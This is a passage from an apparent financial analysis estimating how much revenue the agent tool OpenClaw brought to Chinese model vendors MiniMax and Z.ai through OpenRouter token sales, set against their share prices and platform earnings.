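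Investors were betting on the vendors' future growth. MiniMax's shares rose by more than 230% between its January listing and 2 March, before most of the Chinese public had heard of OpenClaw. In early September, Z.ai's market value was $66 billion, 41 times its August run rate.

OpenClaw probably contributed little to this revenue directly through OpenRouter, and its contribution elsewhere is hard to measure. Its monthly totals suggest that it sent roughly 50 trillion tokens through OpenRouter between February and June. At 14 cents per million, those tokens would have earned all vendors combined about $7 million, or about $31 million without any caching. By comparison, MiniMax and Z.ai earned $197 million from their platforms in the first half of the year. These estimates exclude direct API purchases and subscriptions such as Claw Plan, which were probably worth more than OpenRouter sales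 in China, where users had little reason to go through an American marketplace.
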